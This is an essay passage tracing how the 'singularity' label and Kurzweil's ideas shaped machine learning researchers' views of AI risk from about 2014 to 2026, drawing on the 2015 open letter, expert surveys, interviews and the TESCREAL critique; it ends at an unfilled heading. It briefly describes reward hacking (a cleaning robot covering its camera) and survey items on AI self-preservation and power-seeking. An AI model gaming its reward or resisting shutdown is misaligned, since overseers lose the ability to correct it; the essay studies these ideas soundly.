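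The letter was less of a triumph for the new vocabulary than it looks, because it claims much less than Bostrom's book. LeCun, who had rejected the singularity in February 2014, signed it eleven months later, as did Yudkowsky, but even someone who thought Bostrom completely wrong could have signed it in good conscience. The letter says that AI is progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should look for ways to avoid "potential pitfalls" and make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It does not mention the singularity, superintelligence or extinction, and it traces its concerns to the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009, which had doubted that people would lose control of AI.

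The letter's drafters removed the singularity label and the alarming claim together, so the letter can't be used to separate their effects. LeCun did not need to change his mind, since he could disbelieve Kurzweil's forecast and still want AI systems to work properly.

The press put the alarming claim back. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed 13 outlets that covered it, from the BBC to *Industry Week*. Among MIRI's sympathisers on LessWrong, *Slides online from The Future of AI* welcomed the start of "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream". Research on AI safety was becoming more respectable, but it is much less clear how many of the letter's signatories shared those concerns.

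### Accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, went furthest in describing the subject in the ordinary language of machine learning. It defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a machine learning system because its designers chose the wrong objective, were careless about how it learns, or made some other mistake in building it. It then picks five problems that researchers could already study by experiment. A cleaning robot illustrates them:

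- The robot might knock over a vase because nothing in its objective mentions vases.
- If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it could cover its camera.
- Its owner cannot check every piece of its work, so it has to learn from limited feedback.
- It has to try out new methods of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Habits that it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office.

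"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set aside extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents with the wrong objectives, without calling them false. It said that accidents can be discussed productively without these scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to vague speculation. The paper's first two problems are small versions of Bostrom's, since a robot that covers its camera does what its designers rewarded, not what they wanted. Russell and Norvig had described the same fault in their textbook.

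The most important change was probably in what researchers could do with the subject. Jordan had complained that singularity talk gave him no algorithmic ideas. *Superintelligence* did little to answer this, because even a researcher who finished it fully convinced had no obvious experiment to run. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offered several. If it won over people whom Bostrom had not, that may be because it avoided a disreputable word, but the usable problems seem to me a better explanation.

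The approach had a drawback for people who cared mainly about catastrophe, because a researcher can spend a career on all five problems without believing that AI could ever threaten humanity.

### Kurzweil stays in the picture

Although researchers were learning to discuss safety without Kurzweil, the popular writer Tim Urban used Kurzweil's ideas to introduce the public to AI risk. Urban published a two-part essay, "The AI Revolution", on his blog Wait But Why in January 2015, the same month as the open letter. In the first part, he used Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns to argue that people who judge the future by the recent past expect far too little change. The second part drew heavily on Bostrom. Urban placed Kurzweil in a "Confident Corner" of optimists and Bostrom on an "Anxious Avenue" of worriers.

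Readers thus met Bostrom's warning as the pessimistic side of a debate that Kurzweil had opened, though Bostrom had written only months earlier that his case did not depend on the curves. A sceptical engineer who rejected the extrapolation in part one had good reason to skip part two. But Urban was writing for the general public, so it is hard to tell how much he affected researchers' opinions. He may also have recruited people who would never have read a book from Oxford University Press.

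Kurzweil appeared in person two years later, at the Future of Life Institute's second conference in January 2017. It was held at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. According to the schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), he spoke on the Saturday morning about when and how human-level AI might arrive, after Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and before LeCun. That afternoon he sat on a nine-person panel about what would follow, with Selman, Hassabis, Russell, Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn, David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. The session was called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", the same title as the Puerto Rico session except that Bostrom's term "superintelligence" replaced Good's "intelligence explosion".

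Many leading machine learning researchers came to Asilomar. Bengio gave a talk, Andrew Ng joined a panel on jobs, and Ilya Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow are on the list of participants. Selman and Eric Horvitz, who in 2009 had put Kurzweil's writings at the utopian end of a spectrum of radical views, served on the organising committee that gave him two places on the programme. LeCun followed him, apparently without objecting. This suggests that the association with Kurzweil was less damaging than some advocates feared.

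Conference attendance shows only who accepted an invitation, and researchers who found the subject embarrassing would have stayed at home. Kurzweil had also joined Google as a director of engineering by then, and the schedule lists him as "Ray Kurzweil (Google)", so he came as a colleague from one of the main employers of machine learning researchers. He had also been a sought-after speaker long before AI safety became respectable. His presence at Asilomar kept his association with AI safety visible, but it is poor evidence that the association did harm there.

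### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, a Stanford machine learning researcher and by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted dismissal of these years, and he did not mention the singularity. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quoted him as saying that he put no effort into stopping AI from turning evil, just as he put none into "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said overpopulation there might be a terrible problem in a few hundred years, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. The Splinter article appeared on or shortly before 27 February 2015, according to Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015).

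Ng had technical reasons for thinking AI was that far off. When the interviewer invited him to extend progress in AI and Moore's Law forty years ahead, as Kurzweil would have done, Ng gave an example from translation. The best English-to-Chinese systems had processed nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that the human learning algorithm must be very different and that human-level AI needed new ideas, which faster computers would not supply. He did not know when those ideas would come, and mentioned hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

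Ng's argument about dates is serious and does not depend on any confusion with Kurzweil. He had been a member of the AAAI panel, which never published its reasons for feeling comfortable about AI, and some of the other members may have had similar reasons to his. The weakness of his argument is that nobody can predict when a new idea will come. Ng admitted that he did not know how long it would take, so he had little reason to be confident that it would take centuries.

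The comparison with Mars also assumes that the problem will build up slowly and visibly, like a growing population, so people can wait to deal with it. Those who fear a fast intelligence explosion deny this. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe or eat there.

Ng described the danger less carefully than he argued about dates. He spoke of software that turns "evil" and doubted that AI was on the way to sentience, but AI risk requires neither malice nor consciousness, as the example of the cleaning robot shows. His idea of the danger seems to come much more from films and headlines than from Kurzweil, who was an optimist.

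Ng kept using the comparison but changed the threat he applied it to. In a Quora answer, he applied it to "AI evil superintelligence" (*Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*). Higginbotham (2016) heard him apply it to "killer robots" at a conference in San Francisco (*The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported him applying it to "evil AI killer robots" and saying that the hype was distracting people from the jobs that AI would destroy.

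Bostrom had chosen "superintelligence" partly to avoid the connotations of "singularity", but soon, in the Quora version, one of the best-known people in machine learning was using the new term for something silly. This is a problem for anyone who expected a lot from a change of terms. Much of the scorn had been for the idea of a machine beyond human control, and it continued under the new name.

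### A poor experiment

Nobody seems to have properly tested whether the 2013 name change affected researchers' views of AI risk. Such a test would ask the same researchers the same question before and after the change, and compare them with a group for whom the label had stayed the same. Even then, it would be hard to attribute any change in their answers to the name, because so much else happened at about the same time.

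The biggest change was the progress in AI. Deep learning was producing striking results in speech recognition and image classification, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind. In 2009 the AAAI panel could point to AI researchers' disappointment with their field's pace, but that was much harder to do by 2015. Researchers would have had more reason to think about powerful AI even if MIRI had kept its old name. But success also gave people like Ng valuable products to work on, which made distant dangers look like a distraction.

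AI safety research also gained funding when Musk gave $10 million for it, about fourteen times what MIRI had spent in all of 2013. By the 2017 workshop, the Future of Life Institute's grant holders included established researchers such as Thomas Dietterich, Manuela Veloso and Percy Liang. A grant doesn't guarantee that a researcher shares the funder's views, but it gives a laboratory a respectable reason to take up a subject.

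The physicist Stephen Hawking and Musk signed the letter, bringing prestige that the Singularity Institute had never had. But neither worked on machine learning, and the Splinter article contrasted their warnings with Ng's experience of building AI. The press coverage probably helped by making AI risk familiar and hurt by making it look like a film plot.

On balance, these changes probably made researchers more willing to take AI risk seriously, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2013 would tend to overstate the effect of dropping the singularity label. It could also understate that effect, because the renaming barely reduced the label's use. MIRI was one small organisation, and both interviewers in 2014 asked about the singularity without mentioning MIRI. Kurzweil and Singularity University kept using the word.

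Many of the leading researchers regarded as converts had taken up AI risk before the Singularity Institute changed its name. At least six of the eleven people on the Puerto Rico conference's scientific organising committee had done so in public. Hassabis, Legg and Norvig had spoken at the institute's Summits, Horvitz and Selman had chaired the AAAI panel, and Russell had discussed AI risk in his textbook with Norvig.

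## What surveys and interviews show, 2016 to 2026

AI Impacts, the project that reconstructed Kurzweil's 2045 date, has surveyed thousands of researchers, whereas most stories about researchers who scoffed at the singularity involve one person and one conversation. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 Grace added three more conferences and a journal. The questions stayed nearly identical (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so the answers from different years are roughly comparable.

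The questions about an intelligence explosion and extinction do not mention the singularity, Kurzweil or science fiction, so they measure what researchers think of these ideas without the label.

### The explosion without the name

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked some respondents how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. According to this argument, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, each improvement in AI speeds up technology in general, including AI itself, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster".

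In two further questions, respondents estimated the chance of explosive technological progress, and of AI vastly better than humans, at set times after high-level machine intelligence arrives. The table gives the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
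| Explosive progress within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive progress within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

In 2016, a year after Ng compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars, the typical respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about even odds of being right. This is evidence against the idea that machine learning researchers generally considered the argument crackpottery. Most of them doubted that the explosion would be sudden, giving it only a one in five chance of happening within two years.

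This result is consistent with two opposite views of the label's effect. Researchers may have objected only to the word "singularity" and not to the idea, in which case the label did great harm. Or the word may have made no difference, and they would have given even odds under any heading. Grace would have needed a second group who read the same argument under the heading "the singularity" to tell which view is right.

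Agreement with the argument also says nothing about danger. It concerns the pace of technology, and Kurzweil could have endorsed every step.

### Extinction and loss of control

Grace and colleagues asked about danger separately, and worded the question in three ways. Each respondent saw only one version. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they named different causes or time limits:

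| Wording | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| From human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| From future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because any catastrophe caused by people losing control of advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general question and 661 answered the one about control. With samples of that size, a gap this wide between the means would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The most likely reason for it is that the words "inability to control" made some respondents think of a danger they had not considered.

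Wording made far more difference in another pair of questions. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines could do all tasks better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same odds for all occupations only by 2116. Wording can change researchers' answers a great deal, which makes a label effect more plausible. But the wording about control moved answers in the direction that advocates would have wanted. Naming loss of control outright did not make researchers dismiss the risk, even though it is the part of the subject most likely to remind people of films and the 2009 AAAI panel had listed it among the things to doubt.

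A median of 5 or 10 per cent is also not a great change from that panel's view, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent thinks it unlikely. That person often differs from an advocate in not considering a 5 per cent chance an emergency.

Grace ran the fourth edition in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that she invited 19,874 authors, heard from 2,052 and analysed 1,580 of them. On the general question, the median doubled to 10 per cent. The mean, a better guide to how much opinion shifted, rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few of them change their minds. Across the three versions, only 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 per cent.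 SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article, has matching figures.

The response rate is a more serious problem for anyone studying the label. About 15 per cent of the researchers Grace contacted took part in 2023, and about 10 per cent in 2024. If talk of machines surpassing people embarrasses some researchers, they are the most likely to delete the invitation. In 2023 between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. If everybody who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, the share among all those invited would be only 6 to 8 per cent. That assumption is too extreme to be believable, but the survey cannot rule out a weaker version of it.

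Researchers can also take a danger seriously without making it their main concern. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern with AI. Those researchers could still have given a median probability of 10 per cent in the Grace survey.

### Objections in researchers' own words

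Interviews let researchers bring up Kurzweil themselves. In March 2022 Vael Gates put standard arguments for existential risk to around 100 AI experts and asked what they thought. Severin Field later used these interviews to design a survey, described in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). He transcribed 42 of the interviews, had the language model Claude extract the main objections, and rewrote the top nine as statements that respondents could agree or disagree with. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part.

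| Statement (shortened) | Agree |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that matters | 57% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% |
| General AI is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
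| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce general AI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

None of the nine statements mentions the singularity, Kurzweil, futurists or science fiction. This is some evidence that these associations were not among researchers' most common objections, though weaker than the zero count suggests. Field was looking for beliefs he could test, so a remark such as "this sounds like Kurzweil" would have been of no use to him. Gates's interviewees had also agreed to hear the argument, whereas the researcher in Muehlhauser's 2012 story reacted to the name before hearing it.

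Hardly anyone would give the singularity label as a reason for disbelief. Someone who rejects a claim because of the people associated with it can usually offer a respectable objection when asked, and may sincerely believe it.

Field also invited written comments and printed a selection of 14. Ten answered a question about the top misconception concerning catastrophic risk, and four complained about a text he had given people to read. None contains the word "singularity" or the phrase "science fiction". One mentions movies and one names Kurzweil. Because Field chose which comments to print, these counts are weak evidence of how common such remarks were among the rest.

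The person who commented on Kurzweil objected to "OOM-level improvements in X-years" (OOM means order of magnitude, a factor of ten), and wrote that the idea "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books". This was almost certainly a response to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that was among Field's texts. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) summarises the essay's reasoning, which is that AI has become more capable as companies add data and computing power, that algorithms are also getting more efficient, and that these trends point to general AI within years.

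The essay does extrapolate a trend, so there was good reason to think of Kurzweil. In another of the four complaints, the writer makes the same objection without naming him, arguing that a trend cannot predict the future because a plateau may follow. Both writers would presumably have disliked the essay even if Kurzweil had never published anything. The essay's argument about AI risk used the kind of curve-fitting that Bostrom said the subject could do without, and it drew the usual objection to that method.

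### Four texts and little movement

Field came closer than Grace to testing experimentally how people react to presentation. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked how much they agreed with the nine statements before and after reading it. One text was by Stuart Russell, on myths about AI risk, and another came from Aschenbrenner's essay. The third was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that deals largely with other technologies. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither general AI nor extinction.

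Respondents liked Russell's text best and became slightly more worried overall, but Field found no significant effect from any of the texts. He took this as a sign that researchers hold firm worldviews, though the sample was too small to tell. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about a full point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes somewhat smaller differences detectable, but a single page would rarely change anyone's answer by a full point.

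The texts also differ in author, argument, tone and age. Researchers might prefer Russell to Aschenbrenner because of Russell's standing in the field, his avoidance of trend lines or the quality of what he wrote. Field cites Gates, who had reported a similar preference among machine learning researchers for more technical, less philosophical material by other machine learning researchers. Such material is also less likely to contain the word "singularity", so the preference is consistent with a label effect but is not evidence for one.

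Field argues that scepticism arises because many researchers do not know the literature on AI safety. He found that 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. This is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Just 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, which he wrongly describes in his abstract as the share who had heard of it. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors, 15 per cent thought that one can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

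If this explanation is right, a name that keeps people from reading about AI safety does damage. But the causation could just as well run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to study AI safety. The relationship is also weak for some beliefs. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer. Field recruited most of his safety researchers from the fellowship programme that supported his study, so a few people who were both well read and worried may have strengthened the pattern.

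### Explanations that need no label

Singularity talk was only one thing that could have put researchers off AI safety. Six other explanations are common, and each predicts something the label effect does not.

#### The memory of AI winters

The AI winters followed exaggerated promises. If that history explains researchers' wariness, they should distrust bold promises as much as bold warnings, dislike the subject whatever it is called, and become less wary once AI systems do what was promised. If the label explains it, renaming the subject should be enough to make them less wary.

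In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls attending the 2017 Asilomar conference as an academic AI researcher. A young woman sat down beside him and immediately asked when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He thought, "Whoa, at least buy me a drink first!" He remembers three groups there, from industry, academia and futurism, and says the academics avoided speculation because their field had learned from the AI winters to prefer rigorous results to predictions.

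Conitzer's neighbour at dinner had used Good's term, "intelligence explosion", which Bostrom and Muehlhauser recommended in place of "singularity", and it still startled him. This is one person's account, given nine years later, when he was writing about self-improving AI himself. But a year before the dinner, the median researcher in Grace's survey had given an intelligence explosion about even odds. Researchers may have been willing to entertain the idea on a questionnaire and still have found it embarrassing to discuss. That would explain much of the scorn that advocates met in person, but it leaves open whether the embarrassment came from the AI winters, from Kurzweil or from both.

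Conitzer also reports that academics have since become less reluctant, because so many capabilities already exist that they hardly need to speculate. This shift did not come from a change in vocabulary, and it is what one would expect if memories of AI winters had caused the reluctance.

#### Long timelines

A researcher who expects human-level AI a century from now can accept that it would be dangerous and still work on something else. If this explanation is right, concern should grow as the expected date gets closer.

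Brookings reports that in a survey for AAAI, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. In Field's survey, only 27 per cent thought existing methods could. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and opinion may have changed too. Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent believed general AI already existed, though just over half thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. This was a small poll by a news site, so it deserves little weight.

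The best evidence that timelines matter comes from another of Grace's questions, which summarised Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. This fits the timeline explanation, which predicts that people will accept the problem's importance but put off working on it. Someone repelled by the label would more likely deny that the problem is important.

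Shorter timelines do not increase researchers' concern in a simple or immediate way, if they increase it at all. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but their estimates of extinction risk barely changed. In 2024 the date moved only to 2042, and the estimates rose a little more. Timelines probably affect what researchers choose to work on more than how dangerous they think AI could be.

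#### Nothing to work on

Jordan complained in 2014 that the singularity gave him no algorithmic ideas. If others felt the same, they should be interested in a list of experiments even if it has an embarrassing name, and a respectable name alone should not interest them.

The surveys support half of this. In 2023, 70 per cent of Grace's respondents wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, which she defined to include making machine learning algorithms easier to interpret. Only 17 per cent of Field's respondents called safety work a waste of time. Gates's finding about technical reading material fits as well. But nobody in these studies offered researchers a usable problem under a name they disliked, which a proper test would require.

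#### Careers

People have reasons not to believe their work may be dangerous, especially if it pays well. This predicts that opinions will vary by employer, whatever words people use to describe the risk. In Field's survey, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 3.57 out of 5 among people in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers.

That is the expected order, but the figures are weak evidence. Field's percentages for occupation work out exactly if 86 people answered the question, 14 of them in industry and eight in AI safety. The difference between industry and academia could easily be chance. The safety researchers' answers do differ from the others, but they also have a career interest, because their work depends on the risk being real. Grace's surveys cannot settle the matter, because researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less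 at the conferences she samples from.

Some company researchers do not fit the simple version of this explanation. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and published 12 of them. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews cannot show what company researchers typically think. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her.

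#### Films

Researchers who associate AI safety with Kurzweil would probably complain about predicted dates and exponential curves, while those who associate it with films like *The Terminator* would probably complain about machines becoming conscious and turning evil.

The comments Field printed include both complaints, and the second is more common. Of the ten comments on misconceptions, one dismisses the idea that AI will "develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another contrasts "evil AI destroying humanity" with evil corporations misusing AI, and a third contrasts rogue AI with slow harm to society. The two complaints about curves were responses to a text that contained curves. This suggests that researchers think of films when somebody mentions catastrophe in general and of Kurzweil when they see an extrapolation, though 14 selected comments cannot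 establish it.

Of the 671 respondents Grace asked in 2023, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came almost entirely or to a large extent from misunderstandings of AI research. They did not say which misunderstandings. A researcher who holds this opinion may well discount a warning from outside the field, whatever it calls the risk, unless its author shows that they know the research.

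#### Disagreement on the merits

Finally, researchers may have understood the argument and found it wrong. If so, they should be able to say which step fails, and they should still object to that step after reading more, whatever the argument is called.

Many researchers doubt specific steps in the usual argument that people will lose control of AI. Over a third of Field's respondents believed that future AIs will have no goals of their own, and about as many believed that people can always turn an AI off. Either belief, if true, defeats the argument. Grace asked roughly 650 people how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median respondent gave only one trait less than an even chance: taking actions to gain power, on which the argument most depends. By contrast, 82 per cent thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find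 unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Researchers who expect this but doubt that AIs will seek power are distinguishing between steps of the argument, which they would not need to do if they were only reacting to the word "singularity".

These disagreements are not all technical. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society differ mainly in how they interpret the history of technology, including how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict and what shape progress takes. They also point out that Kurzweil's apparent mysticism led others to drop the movement's language, but doubt that those people dropped its assumptions too. To the extent that they are right, a critic who is reminded of Kurzweil by a paper that never mentions him may have recognised an idea the paper shares with him.

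Brookings rejects Kurzweil's reasoning from exponential growth but concludes that the alignment problem is real and that people will eventually have to solve it.

Among the explanations, disagreement on the merits and long timelines have the most numerical evidence, and the AI winters have the best testimony. This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from the label as well. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2100 and thinks the off switch will work may also dislike the word "singularity", but an opinion survey will record only the two views about AI and not the reaction to the word.

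### An experiment with two names

None of these studies randomly varied the name of the organization making the case for AI risk. An experimenter could give the same one-page summary of that case to two random groups of machine learning researchers, attributing it for example to the Institute for Singularity Studies in one group and the Institute for Machine Intelligence in the other, and then count how many people in each group choose to read a longer version. Both names would have to be invented, because many researchers now have opinions about MIRI.

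The number of people this takes depends on how large the effect is. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who read on in the two groups and p is their average, each group needs

n = [1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose that 30 per cent of people read on under the singularity name and 40 per cent under the other. The formula then gives 356 people per group, or 712 in total. At a response rate of 10 per cent, that requires about 7,100 invitations, well under half the number Grace sent in December 2024. Detecting a difference half as large, between 30 and 35 per cent, requires 1,377 people per group. The total of 2,754 is almost exactly the number who took part in her 2023 survey.

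The invitation must not reveal the name, or the people it offends will drop out before anyone can count them. Alternatively, the invitation itself could test the names, with each group seeing one of the two as the sender. Everyone on the list would then count, including those who deleted the message. If 10 per cent of people normally open the summary, about 3,850 addresses per group would be enough to detect a rise to 12 per cent.

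Readers should also rate the argument. If the name changes how many people open the summary but not how they rate it, the name only reduces the audience. If the ratings differ too, the name also affects how readers judge the argument. Half of each group could get a version with an added paragraph of Kurzweil-style curves, to separate dislike of the word from dislike of the reasoning. The same 712 people would be enough to measure the average effect of the name and of the curves. Testing whether the curves do more harm under one name than the other would take about four times as many.

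The experimenter should also record age and field, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. One LessWrong reader in 2012 had thought better of Yudkowsky while mistaking him for Kurzweil. An older researcher who remembers the AI winters may react differently from a student who has never heard of either man.

Such an experiment would measure how the word affects researchers now, but not how it affected researchers in 2008, when Kurzweil's book was recent and the AI field had achieved much less.

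## The transhumanist lineage as an argument against AI safety, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who associated concern about AI risk with Kurzweil had mostly found it silly. From about 2022, critics increasingly used the same history to argue that the concern was sinister. They said that people who warn about superintelligent machines took their ideas from transhumanism, and that transhumanism grew out of eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children.

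Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made this case most fully in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Torres is a former member of the movement whose CV lists a 2017 visit to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and a 2018 chapter on prioritizing the control of superintelligence. At a 2023 event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave three reasons for leaving: reading scholars who weren't white men, finding the philosophical arguments weaker than expected, and learning how utopian movements had turned violent.

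For years, Gebru could ignore these ideas. She recalled that many people in the field laughed at Elon Musk when he compared AI to the devil about a decade earlier. She took up the subject because people with such views now funded or ran the companies that dominated her field, and she felt they were keeping her from doing her job.

### Seven movements in one word

Torres explained that the acronym began as a way to save space. To describe Bostrom's background, the two had to say that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, worked closely with rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism. They then had to do the same for the next person. TESCREAL puts the movements into one word:

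| Letter | Movement | Central idea | Associated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | Technology should enhance human bodies and minds | Julian Huxley |
| E | Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More |
| S | Singularitarianism | Machines that improve themselves will soon surpass people | Ray Kurzweil |
| C | Cosmism | Posthumans should spread into space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
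| R | Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| EA | Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill |
| L | Longtermism | The far future matters most, because most people could live there | Nick Bostrom |

Torres acknowledged that "singularity" has several definitions and considered Good's intelligence explosion the most influential. Globaia was less careful in its digest of the paper, where its definition combines accelerating progress, self-improving AI and the merger of people with machines. Yudkowsky had called this mixture "Singularity paste" in 2007.

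### The line from eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. Its followers encouraged some people to have children and prevented others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering had made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave and trace the rest of the bundle to it.

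Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the seven movements they call the TESCREAL bundle share a history and many members, a belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry. They draw on the movements' own writings, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics.

Transhumanism's earliest link to eugenics is solid. Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But this matters little in judging someone who joined the Extropians' email list in the 1990s, unless that person also held the beliefs that made eugenics objectionable.

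Gebru and Torres argue that some transhumanists held eugenic views. They cite 1996 messages in which leading members of the Extropians mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and others worried that the media would call them neo-Nazis. They also note that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. Bostrom added in the same passage that human evolution was too slow for this to matter before other developments overtook it, which weakens the example.

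More recently, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people's potential usefulness. According to Carla Cremer, a former member of the movement, a candidate with a normal IQ of 100 would have lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them. The system also scored people who worked on AI higher than those who worked on poverty or climate change. This is one person's account of a trial, but it shows a preoccupation with measured intelligence long after the Extropians.

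The link between the bundle and the companies building general AI is much stronger than the link with eugenics. Thiel's investment in DeepMind probably grew out of the Singularity Summit. Gebru also pointed to Anthropic, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars from supporters of effective altruism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepted that Microsoft and Google want profits but called the bundle "no less integral" to the race to build general AI. Nobody has shown how to separate the two motives, so it is harder to say how much of the race these ideas caused. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on general AI don't hold these views.

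*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, mainly targets the attempt to build general AI, but it also implicates AI safety. It accuses the movement to build general AI of using the language of safety "to evade accountability" for systems that harm marginalised groups. On this view, a company that warns of extinction can call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and exploits the workers who filter their output.

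### An email from 1996

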